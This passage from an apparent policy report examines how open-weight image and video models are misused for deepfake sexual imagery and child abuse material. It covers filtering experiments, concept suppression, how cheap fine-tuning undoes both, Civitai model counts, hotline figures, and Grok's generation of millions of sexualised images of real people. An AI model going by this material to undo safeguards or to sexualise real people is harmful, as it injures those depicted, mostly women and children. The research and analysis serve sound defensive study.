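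Creţu and colleagues also measured how much protection comes from filtering children out of training data. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a lawful substitute for CSAM and asked people to judge the results. With one filtered model, a user needed 12 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one such picture, which implies that about 22% of prompts succeeded. Koltermann puts the extra effort compared with an unfiltered model at about ten prompts at most.

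The children in the filtered models' pictures also looked at least six years older on average, so filtering had weakened the concept but not removed it. The filtered model with the larger training set needed only nine prompts. Commercial training sets are far larger, and the researchers expect filtering to work less well on them because more unwanted pictures get past the filter.

### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

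The best-known evidence that filtering changes what people do with a model comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI trained version 1 on web images with little filtering, then removed adult content from the training data for version 2. It did not report how it filtered the data for the next version, SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai that people had built on each version, and compared how many were tagged as sexual with how many were not. The last three rows of the table are based on their figures.

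| | Version 1 | Version 2 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Sexual pictures in the training data | Barely filtered | Filtered | Not reported |
| Sexual models on Civitai | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to other models | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other models | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |
| Models of every kind | About 112,700 | About 1,100 | About 46,600 |
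| Sexual share of all models | 33% | 17% | 41% |

If r is the ratio of sexual to other models, the sexual share is r/(1 + r). For version 1, that is 0.49/1.49, or 33%.

The sexual share of models fell by about half from version 1 to version 2. The number of sexual models fell about 200-fold, but the total number of models fell about 100-fold, so the raw count makes filtering look more effective than the share does. If a third of version 2's models had been sexual, as with version 1, there would have been about 370 of them instead of 186.

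Filtering accounts for more than the halving, because users abandoned version 2 partly due to the filter. Kamachee and colleagues quote one Reddit user who gave this reason and another who also complained that the model was poor at celebrities and artists' styles. Version 2 also had a different text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers, so some people may have left for reasons unrelated to sexual content. The filter reduced the number of sexual models by a factor of between about two and 200, depending on how much of the general decline it caused, which nobody has measured.

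The searches for finished images have the same problem. Three search terms for sexual content returned 128 results for version 2, at least 179,345 for version 1 and at least 300,000 for SDXL. Without a matching count of other images, we can't tell whether version 2 is less sexual or just less popular. Both sets of counts also include lawful adult material, so they measure sexual use in general, not NCII specifically.

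SDXL fits the pattern, since sexual models rebounded once Stability AI stopped reporting a filter. Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company had resumed training on sexual images. They may be right, but they infer this largely from how people used SDXL, so SDXL isn't independent proof that training data determines use.

In its technical report on the Wan 2.1 video models, Alibaba wrote only one sentence about filtering, which said that it had used "computed NSFW scores" (NSFW, or "not safe for work", mostly means sexual) to filter all the training data. The company did not give the cut-off, the share of data it removed or any test of the result, so readers learn little about how well the filtering worked.

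Wan 2.x nevertheless accounted for 62% of the search results for sexual video models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41% of the results for other video models. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that the filter was weak, but popularity is a poor test of a filter. Mochi 1, whose developer reported no filtering, accounted for 14% of the results for other video models but under 1% of those for sexual ones. People who make sexual videos may have preferred Wan because it made better videos.

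### An experiment that changes only the data

Stable Diffusion's versions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of filtering. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter flow model several times, changing only the training pictures. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which supplied some of the computing power and has an interest in the results because it filters its own data. The team has released the models and the pictures they generated so that other researchers can check the results.

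The researchers started with about 7.9 million computer-generated pictures. A classifier labelled 96,000 of them, or 1.2%, as unsafe, across nine categories that included violence, weapons and self-harm as well as nudity and sexual content. The researchers removed all the unsafe pictures for one model and duplicated them for others. Then they gave every model the same 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to get unsafe pictures.

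| Training pictures | Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| About 8 million | 5% | 25.5% |
| About 8 million | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Models trained on a larger share of unsafe pictures generated more unsafe pictures, but the effect diminished as the share grew. Nearly doubling the share from 5% to 9.6% raised the rate of unsafe output by less than one percentage point. The share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to a rate of 20.6% in a set of 8 million and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. How often the model saw each picture made little difference, since training for twice as long in a further test with 0.6% unsafe data only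 raised the rate from 18.4% to 18.8%.

Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. It also made no difference to ordinary users, because every model produced unsafe pictures for only about 1% of harmless prompts. Filtering helped only with prompts designed to elicit unsafe pictures, so a developer that tested just everyday requests would wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

More surprisingly, the rate was still 16.6% when the training set contained no pictures that the classifier labeled unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues first suspected that the classifier had missed some, so they rebuilt the set using only pictures that four classifiers all labeled safe. The rate fell only to 13.6%. With real web photographs instead of computer-generated pictures, it rose to 23.1%. They conclude that the model was probably combining safe parts into unsafe pictures, much as Creţu and colleagues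 feared could happen with CSAM.

Changing the text encoder helped more than a stricter filter. With an encoder that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe meanings, the rate fell to 9.6%, compared with 20.6% for the model with unfiltered data and the standard encoder. However, a developer has to choose the encoder before the main training run and can't easily replace it later.

Nudity and sexual content were the categories most sensitive to the training data. At the 1.2% level, nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe training pictures and added 1.8 percentage points to the unsafe output. Weapons made up a larger share of those pictures, 37.5%, but added only 0.8 points. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship, perhaps because they depend more on a scene's context than on how a particular object looks. Filtering is therefore likely to reduce sexual images more than the overall figures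 suggest.

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. The rate of nudity stayed flat while the rate of self-harm rose, which suggests that developers have been filtering sexual content and little else. Model size doesn't seem to explain the increase, since tripling the number of parameters in the controlled experiment left the rates almost unchanged. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a separate set of tests on eight open models, found more risk in models that made better pictures.

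All these percentages depend on automatic classifiers. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, found that such classifiers substantially overstate practical risk because they count garbled images and images that don't match the prompt. In *No Safe Dose*, the cleanest model's unsafe rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, but all four gave it a lower rate than the models trained on 1.2% and 5% unsafe data. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. The experiment also provides no direct evidence about CSAM or NCII, which Friedrich and colleagues could not lawfully train on or test for.

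### Suppressing what a model has already learned

A developer often discovers that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and fixing it may mean training the model again from scratch. Concept suppression takes much less computation because it starts from the finished model. The developer fine-tunes the model's weights until prompts for the unwanted content produce something else, such as a harmless picture or plain noise. The developer also continues to train the model on ordinary pictures so that it doesn't lose unrelated abilities.

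Suppression often stops the usual prompts for a concept from working but leaves the concept in the weights. Researchers at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering tested versions of Stable Diffusion that supposedly could no longer make unsafe images. With specially constructed inputs, they recovered virtually every kind of unsafe image that the original could make, which suggests that the suppressed models had mainly learned to ignore certain words.

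Some newer methods try to remove the underlying ability and make it hard to relearn. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two kinds of training. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, which preserves the model's general ability. The other uses examples of the unwanted content and adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −E‖ε̂ − ε‖² + β · L_noise

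Here ε is again the noise, ε̂ is the model's prediction of it, and E means the average over many examples. The minus sign makes training increase the squared error instead of shrinking it, so the model gets worse at the unwanted pictures. L_noise measures how far the model's internal calculations for those pictures are from random noise. Shrinking L_noise scrambles the information that later fine-tuning could otherwise build on. β sets the balance between the two aims.

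### What fine-tuning brings back

Even fine-tuning on harmless pictures can weaken a safeguard. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers labeled safe. The unsafe rate rose for every model. Among those trained on about 8 million pictures, it rose most for the one with perfectly filtered data, from 16.6% to 25.3%. That model remained the safest of the group, but its lead over the one with 9.6% unsafe data shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The researchers think this may be because the photographs made the models more capable and realistic in general. Abdalla and colleagues found the opposite effect. After they suppressed sexual content in their model, further training on a harmless subject made it more resistant to relearning that content, which they could not yet explain.

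Han and colleagues tested more than 200 models that people had modified and shared on Hugging Face, using three established ways of getting a model to break its rules. Many of the models kept some of their safety, even without any added safeguard. Others were high-risk, including some that their makers openly advertised for sexual content and some that looked harmless before testing. Ordinary customisation therefore doesn't reliably destroy a safeguard, though these results are little guide to what happens when people set out to destroy one.

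Creţu and colleagues showed that even perfect filtering of the training data doesn't stop people who can fine-tune a model. They tested Stable Diffusion with a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was finished, so it could not have been in the training data. No prompt could produce the character. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed it wearing glasses, as requested, so the model had learned the new character and could combine it with concepts from its original training. In their other tests, users needed almost as few prompts with fine-tuned filtered models as with unfiltered ones. Filtering also had no measurable effect on how well a model could learn a particular person's appearance.

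The researchers express what a safeguard should achieve as a minimum time:

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

In this formula, t₁ is the time it takes to alter the model, t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a likely success. The developer chooses t_max, the time it wants an abuser to need, perhaps 20 years. People usually can't alter a hosted model, so its developer has to make Q very large. With an open-weight model, a user can alter the model once, which takes t₁, and permanently lower Q. The researchers argue that t₁ should therefore be close to the effort of training a model from scratch, but for existing models it is less than an hour on one cheaply rented graphics processor.

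Resistant suppression is meant to raise t₁, which researchers usually measure in fine-tuning steps. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) compared ordinary suppression with a resistant version on Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuning both on harmful pictures. The original model had an unsafe score of 71.1, where higher is worse.

| Fine-tuning steps | Unsafe score with ordinary suppression | Unsafe score with resistant suppression |
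|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 39.4 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 48.6 | 33.8 |
| 200 | 54.2 | 33.8 |
| 300 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

Ordinary suppression had lost about half of its effect after 50 steps and nearly four fifths after 300. The resistant version held up well for 50 steps but had lost about three fifths of its effect after 300.

Abdalla and colleagues did much better a year later. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on pornography, their model still returned noise or failed pictures when asked for sexual content, but it could learn harmless subjects normally. An earlier resistant method had also blocked sexual content, but only by damaging the model's ability to learn anything. The researchers didn't test beyond 2,500 steps, so the model may be able to resist more fine-tuning than that.

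When the researchers in the same study suppressed an artist's style instead of sexual content, the model fully resisted fine-tuning for only about 600 steps. It then began to reproduce the fine-tuning pictures, although it still couldn't apply the style to new subjects. All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a small model from 2022, and suppressed one concept at a time. The test of sexual content used only 40 pictures, half to build the defence and half to attack it. Abdalla and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee immunity and that better attacks might defeat it.

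Resistant methods have usually done worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report resistance to thousands of examples, while outside testers have found that the best methods last several hundred steps and standard ones fail within dozens. Much of that evidence comes from language models, so it may not apply exactly to image generators.

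Even 2,500 steps is a small obstacle. Creţu and colleagues ran 5,000 steps in 16 minutes on a single data-centre processor, and at that speed 2,500 would take eight minutes. A newer and larger model would need more time and memory, but Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may still take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether having to collect suitable training pictures would slow an abuser down much.

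Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models "no protection", whereas Kamachee and colleagues consider it a substantial barrier. They are describing different users. A determined person with some technical skill can undo the filtering in an afternoon. But most users of Stable Diffusion 2 didn't, even though it would have taken little effort, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that many of those who make abusive pictures are teenagers with little skill.

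A small barrier may deter people less than the experience with version 2 suggests, because version 1 was still available and needed no extra work. If every good open model were filtered, more people would have a reason to fine-tune one. One person can also put the missing ability into an adapter and share it, and for everyone who downloads it, t₁ is only the download time.

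## How much misuse has followed open releases?

Shared adapters are the easiest form of misuse to count, because the sites that host them list each file with its name, tags and download count. Nobody keeps a similar record of the pictures people make at home. Most studies therefore count tools, and the evidence about finished pictures comes mainly from hotlines that handle child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

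### Models of real people

Three researchers at the University of Oxford collected data for *Deepfakes on Demand* on every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". Uploaders used the tag almost entirely for models that make lifelike pictures of an identifiable person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these deepfake models, and people had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were tagged as adapters. One of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google sells hosted image generators that compete with open ones, but the counts come from Civitai's records.

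The people copied weren't all famous. More than 1,000 of the models had an Instagram tag, and one copied a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs, and many people have posted that many on social media. About 2,800 accounts had shared at least one "Celebrity" model. Half of them had shared exactly one, though a single account had shared 975.

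Download counts measure how many copies of a model left the site, not how people used them. One person may collect hundreds of models and never use them, while another downloads one and makes thousands of pictures, some or all of them harmless. Fifteen million downloads would lead to 1.5 million sexual pictures if one download in ten led to one picture, or 150 million if one in a hundred led to 1,000. Both rates are guesses, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

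Downloads are better evidence of how widely demand is spread. The average model had about 430 downloads, and the 100 most popular together had 1.4 million, less than a tenth of the total. Removing the models of the biggest stars would therefore have left most downloads unaffected.

The evidence of sexual intent is indirect. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise a model for that purpose. Only 0.2% of the models were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted a woman, and 14 depicted pornographic performers. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate pictures with the models, so they could not check how sexual or lifelike the results were.

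The study's best-known figure, that 96% of deepfake models target women, comes from a smaller sample. The researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or FLUX in their names, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand. They judged that 2,083 of these copied a real person, and that 2,008 of those depicted women. On Civitai, models of women received 98% of the downloads.

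The hand-labelled sample also gives some evidence about the effect of a single release. FLUX.1 came out in August 2024, and uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped that month. On Civitai, 35% of the FLUX adapters in the sample copied a real person's likeness, compared with 11% of the Stable Diffusion adapters. By December, people had downloaded those FLUX likeness adapters about 722,000 times, nearly as often as they had downloaded the Stable Diffusion ones in two years.

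FLUX.1 may have attracted new people to deepfakes, or it may have given existing makers a better tool. The jump in total uploads suggests it did more than replace Stable Diffusion, but the sample may exaggerate the difference between the two models. Uploaders had little reason to put "Stable Diffusion" in a model's name when almost every model on the site was built on it, so a search by name could miss many older deepfakes. The figures also predate FLUX.2, the generation Cinder tested for this kind of abuse.

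*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025), a second study of Civitai over nearly the same period, found 33,804 adapters flagged as copies of real people, or 15% of all adapters on the site. This is almost the same total as in the first study, which makes the count more credible, but both studies cover largely the same files, so adding their totals would count most models twice.

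To find out whom the models copied, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the files and asked three language models to identify each person. They kept a result only if at least two models agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group, and performers in pornography were the second largest among women. The method can identify only people with a public record, so an adapter trained on someone's classmate would probably not be counted.

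Wagner and Cetinic also analysed the records of 40.6 million pictures on Civitai. The share rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Civitai uses five ratings, and the researchers appear to count everything above the lowest, so the 80% includes suggestive pictures as well as pornography. The share is also a poor measure of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), because Civitai barred explicit pictures of real people. The researchers think the site encouraged sensational content by letting users reward creators with a virtual currency, which may explain some of the increase.

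The captions used to train the models are more troubling. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models. Of those with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual label, and 5.6% had labels that typically refer to sexualised depictions of minors, though the two groups may overlap. Software trained on an anime picture site wrote many of these labels automatically, so a label does not prove what the uploader intended. The labels do suggest that some popular adapters were trained on pictures a careful developer would not have used.

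### Models advertised for prohibited uses

Civitai is the largest of several sites where people share image models. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight of these sites for models openly advertised for purposes that the sites' own rules prohibit or restrict. They drew 99 search terms from the rules and used a language model to classify each result's purpose from its description. They found 23,947 such models uploaded between October 2022 and May 2026, including 10,678 on Civitai.

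The total overstates abuse in some ways and understates it in others. The researchers counted a model if any of the sites restricted its purpose, even if the site hosting it did not. Three quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of which may be lawful, and 38% were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property. The researchers also counted each version and each copy on another site separately, and 41% of the models were copies that one site had taken from another. But the search missed any model whose uploader avoided the obvious words, and the researchers call their total a lower bound.

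Their software also made mistakes. Two experts checked 500 models and found that 88% of the labels the software had assigned were correct, and that it had assigned 94% of the labels it should have.

Only 935 of the models were for copying real people, far fewer than the roughly 34,000 in the two earlier studies. This does not show that deepfake models have become rare, because most keyword searches would miss a model named after an actress with no sexual words in its description, and Civitai had banned models of real people a year before the count ended. Wang and colleagues also excluded models that only edit uploaded pictures, which are among the most useful for undressing someone in a photograph.

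They classed another 1,105 models as advertised for sexual content involving minors. The total does not separate models that make drawings from those that make lifelike pictures. It is still high for public sites, seven of which publish rules on what users may upload.

Old releases account for most of these tools. Of the 22,135 models whose makers named a base model, 79% were built on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2 or on two later families derived from SDXL. Stability AI had published Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL by July 2023. The count favours older models because it covers everything uploaded since 2022, but it shows how long people keep building on a release. Publishing a well-protected model today does not remove the thousands of tools built on unprotected ones.

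Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the specialised models against 18 of the general-purpose models they came from. Another AI model scored how harmful the pictures were, from 1 to 5. On prompts matching their advertised purpose, the specialised models scored 3.42 on average, compared with 3.07 for the originals. The originals could therefore already produce much of the prohibited content, and specialisation made the output moderately more harmful. But the test used only two prompts for each kind of harm, too few to show how much an adapter adds to a model's ability to produce NCII in particular.

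Some people use these models through commercial services instead of running them at home. Two such services offered 3,930 of the models through programming interfaces, but they don't disclose how often people use the models.

### How quickly people adopted Wan 2.1

Alibaba released Wan 2.1 in February 2025. According to 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine*, hobbyists who make AI pornography began using it within about 24 hours and shared dozens of short videos. Someone had already made an adapter for a particular sexual act. Users in a separate group devoted to non-consensual images of real people were discussing how advanced the model was, and one compared it favourably with Tencent's HunyuanVideo, released a few months earlier.

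404 Media observed a few online groups, so its report shows how quickly people acted but not how many did. It describes interest in using Wan to depict real people, which is weaker evidence than finished videos of them. Still, people acted so quickly that a developer has little chance to correct a mistake before those most interested in abusing the model download it.

Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure which models people used after release. They compared Wan 2.x with nine other open-weight video families by counting search results on three general and three sexual Reddit forums, each with more than 100,000 members. They also counted models on Civitai and in an archive of the site, and finished videos on Civitai. They then calculated each family's share of the sexual results and of the rest.

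| Search | Wan's share of sexual results | Wan's share of other results | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 40.1% | 15.8% | 2.54 |
| Models on Civitai and an archive | 62.0% | 41.2% | 1.50 |
| Videos on Civitai | 94.1% | 90.6% | 1.04 |

Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos, so the Civitai figures mainly show that it was the open video model most people used for everything. On Reddit, by contrast, Wan was two and a half times as prominent in the sexual forums as in the general ones.

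The ratio does understate the difference for a model this dominant. With 90.6% of the ordinary videos, Wan's ratio could never exceed 1.10, even if it had made every sexual video on the site. An odds ratio avoids this ceiling. If s is Wan's share of sexual results and o is its share of the others, the odds ratio is

OR = [s / (1 − s)] / [o / (1 − o)]

In every search, a Wan result is more likely to be sexual than a result for the other families combined. The odds are about 1.6 times as high for videos on Civitai, 2.3 times for models and 3.6 times for Reddit. The difference is smallest for finished videos, which are the most direct evidence of use.

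The Reddit figures are stronger but less reliable. A search result may be a question or a complaint instead of a video. Some model names, such as Cosmos and Mochi, are also ordinary words, and any unrelated matches in the general forums would make Wan's share there look smaller than it was.

Kamachee and colleagues name three other families as disproportionately sexual, but the evidence for those is mixed. Stable Video Diffusion accounted for 46% of the sexual results on Reddit, a larger share than Wan's, and 24% of the non-sexual results, but it was slightly underrepresented among sexual models on Civitai. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each had a ratio above 1 in only one of the three searches. Wan is the only family that was overrepresented in all three.

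None of these searches counted NCII itself. Looking for it would have been legally and ethically hazardous, so Kamachee and colleagues assumed that models popular for sexual content in general are also popular for NCII. This is reasonable because both uses need a model that can depict sex convincingly, but NCII also requires the model to preserve a real person's face, which pornography of invented characters does not. Two models with equal shares of sexual videos could therefore differ greatly in how often people use them to make NCII. The ten families in the comparison also exclude hosted services, although people have misused at least one such service, xAI's Grok, on a large scale.

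### What the hotlines have counted

Child-protection hotlines receive finished pictures and videos, including illegal ones that researchers cannot look for. AI-related reports to the main American hotline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. They reached 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

Most of that increase came from Amazon, which filed about 1.1 million of the reports after scanning pictures and videos from the public web that it planned to use to train its own models. These reports were not about people generating abuse imagery. An NCMEC director called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) and said Amazon had provided almost no information about it. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law,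 later described all of these reports as matches with known images of real victims.

Amazon later had people review the material and concluded that 99.6% of its reports were false alarms. It confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671. Most of the 1.5 million AI-related reports were therefore mistakes about material that AI did not make.

NCMEC divides the remaining reports as follows. Each figure is a minimum.

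| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000 |
| Trying to generate abuse imagery from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
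| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |

These add up to about 330,000, roughly five times the total for 2024. About 182,000 concern people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated CSAM, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The growth is probably real, but some of it may come from companies looking harder or reporting more. Companies submitted more than 99% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that NCMEC received in 2025.

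The reports depend on companies, and no company sees what people generate at home unless they later put it online. The reports therefore probably overrepresent hosted services, and a rise in the total cannot show that open models are responsible.

NCMEC staff also classed more than 158,000 individual pictures and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000. Reports from companies in 2025 alone contained 61.8 million files, though NCMEC did not label all of them. AI-generated material is still a small part of what the hotline handles, but staff may miss more of it as it becomes harder to distinguish from photographs.

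The most dramatic statistic comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, whose *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) announced a 26,362% rise in lifelike AI videos of child sexual abuse. The Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reported the counts as 13 videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The increase is alarming in absolute terms, but the percentage is so high mostly because the 2024 count was so small. If analysts had found 13 more videos in 2024, the rise would have been about 13,000%.

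Other IWF counts for the same two years give very different impressions. The 2024 figures for images, and for images and videos together, are calculated from the IWF's percentages.

| IWF count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI videos | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| AI images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | About −36% |
| AI images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | +154% |

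The combined total comes from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), and the number of reports comes from its *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The 2025 figures for images and videos don't quite add up to the total, probably because the IWF published them at different times. Even so, the number of images it found seems to have fallen by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply.

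Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have come across fewer large collections of images. The IWF counts what its analysts find and assess, so its figures are careful evidence that the material exists but not a representative sample of the internet. Analysts then found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

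The AI videos also tend to be more extreme than other abuse videos. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of them fell into the most serious category under British law, compared with 43% of the others. Part of the difference may be that video generators let people create scenes without having to film them.

The surge in videos came in the year Alibaba released Wan 2.1 and 2.2, so open weights may have contributed. But hosted video generators also improved greatly that year, and neither hotline's headline figures show which models people used.

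### Harm to the people depicted

These sources mention victims far less often than files. NCMEC reports more than 275 identified children who were direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. One of its pages gives the period as 2024 and 2025, and another counts from 2023. In many cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. The true number is certainly higher, because the count includes a child only after someone finds the picture and identifies the child in it.

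In the first half of 2026, British children used the Report Remove service to report 420 cases of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that people may have made some of these images with ordinary editing software. The figures also leave out cases where the child didn't know about the images or the service.

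Surveys reach people who never report anything, but it is hard to estimate the number of victims from the results. *Deepfakes on Demand* cites a survey that found 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. One picture could lead hundreds of students at a large school to answer yes. A British survey found that 13% of teenagers had experienced a sexual deepfake, but that includes seeing one of somebody else.

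The harm to an individual can be severe even when the number of pictures is small. Wagner and Cetinic cite research in which the consequences of a pornographic deepfake ranged from a minor nuisance to suicide or the murder of the woman depicted, depending on her circumstances. They add that many of the YouTubers and Instagram users whose likenesses people copy could not afford to have images removed once they had spread widely. Kamachee and colleagues describe psychological, financial and reputational harm that falls mostly on women and girls.

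Blackmailers no longer need a real picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image, so the offender generated one and used it to threaten the child. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after someone blackmailed them for money over sexual images. That figure covers every kind of image, and NCMEC does not give a separate one for cases involving AI.

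AI can also harm people whose abuse ended years ago. Offenders alter old photographs of known victims to make new material, so a survivor may face images of abuse that never took place. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) warns that this revictimises survivors and that the growing volume overwhelms investigators. The evidence comes mostly from analysts and police, who see many cases but cannot say how common each kind of harm is.

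### Measuring supply, use and abuse

Researchers can measure the public supply of models fairly well. Two teams using different labels counted the deepfake models on Civitai, and their totals were within 2% of each other. Anyone can repeat such a count while the site remains searchable, and the upload dates show how supply changes after a release.

Use is much harder to measure. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that 34 services offering AI-made intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. This is evidence of wide interest, but a visitor may leave without making anything, and the services rarely reveal which models they run. Someone who makes pictures on a home computer and never shares them doesn't appear in any of the counts, and the person depicted may never find out.

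The research also has a geographic gap. Kamachee and colleagues searched only English-language platforms, but one study they cite found that South Korean singers and actresses made up 53% of the people targeted in deepfake pornography. The largest groups of victims may be in places that few of these researchers have studied.

Nobody has measured the share of abuse that depends on open weights. Researchers would need to know which model made each picture, but pictures generated on home computers usually carry no reliable record of their origin. Police could record the software they find on offenders' computers and publish the totals. Those figures would cover only the people police catch, but would be more direct evidence than download counts or search results.

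## Would the misuse have happened without open weights?

Nobody records which model made each abusive picture, so the best substitute is to compare what people could do before and after a release. Kapoor and colleagues designed their marginal-risk framework for this comparison. For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they describe the threat as individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, who sexualise pictures of public figures or people they know. How much a release adds to the threat depends on the tools those people already have, so the answer is different for Stable Diffusion in 2022 than for an image editor released today.

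### Stable Diffusion in 2022

Sexual fakes were common long before Stable Diffusion. Skilled users could put one person's face on another's body in Photoshop, and face-swapping and undressing programs spread from 2017. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2020 report of a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

Kamachee and colleagues describe the limits of these tools. Photoshop took time and experience, and early AI generators often produced obvious fakes. The older tools were also inflexible, whereas a diffusion model can draw a new scene from a written description.

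Defences were already weak. Face-swapping software ran on ordinary computers and had spread too widely for anyone to withdraw it. Social networks could remove the pictures, and a non-profit called StopNCII coordinated takedowns across platforms, but its system relied on recognising known images, so it did little against tools that make new ones in seconds.

At first, people mostly used Stable Diffusion to make non-consensual intimate images (NCII) of celebrities. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that needs only three to five photographs, appeared in September 2022, a month after Stability AI published the weights. It extended the threat to anyone with a few pictures online. Other people then built simple interfaces and ready-made settings for users with no technical skill, and none of them needed Stability AI's permission. A hosted service can also offer fine-tuning, but it can refuse to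 train on a stranger's photographs.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks. DreamBooth also illustrates this weakness, because an analyst comparing Stable Diffusion with Photoshop in August 2022 would have had to anticipate a method that appeared the following month.

The available figures suggest that abuse grew quickly. Kamachee and colleagues cite a report by the company ActiveFence, which found that online threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. This figure counts threads rather than images, and interest in AI generators of every kind was growing. But Kapoor and colleagues also point to several real incidents involving open models, and they seem right that Stable Diffusion and similar models added considerable risk.

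It is harder to say how much of that risk came from publishing the weights. Researchers later got some sexual images past the safeguards of the hosted DALL-E 2, which was about as capable, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that it was used to make NCII at scale. Hosting was only part of the reason, because OpenAI had also filtered the training data, the prompts and the finished images. A fairer test of hosting itself would be a capable hosted model with few of these protections, such as the one Elon Musk's company xAI provided in December 2025.

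### Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owned at the time. Users could reply to someone's photograph, ask Grok to change it, and see the result posted publicly. According to Virginia's lawsuit, as described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users that December.

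Even before that, xAI had allowed Grok to make sexual videos, which is unusual for a leading hosted generator. When Kamachee and colleagues sampled Reddit in November 2025, Grok accounted for 12.7% of the results on sexual forums.

Requests to undress people surged after 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times).

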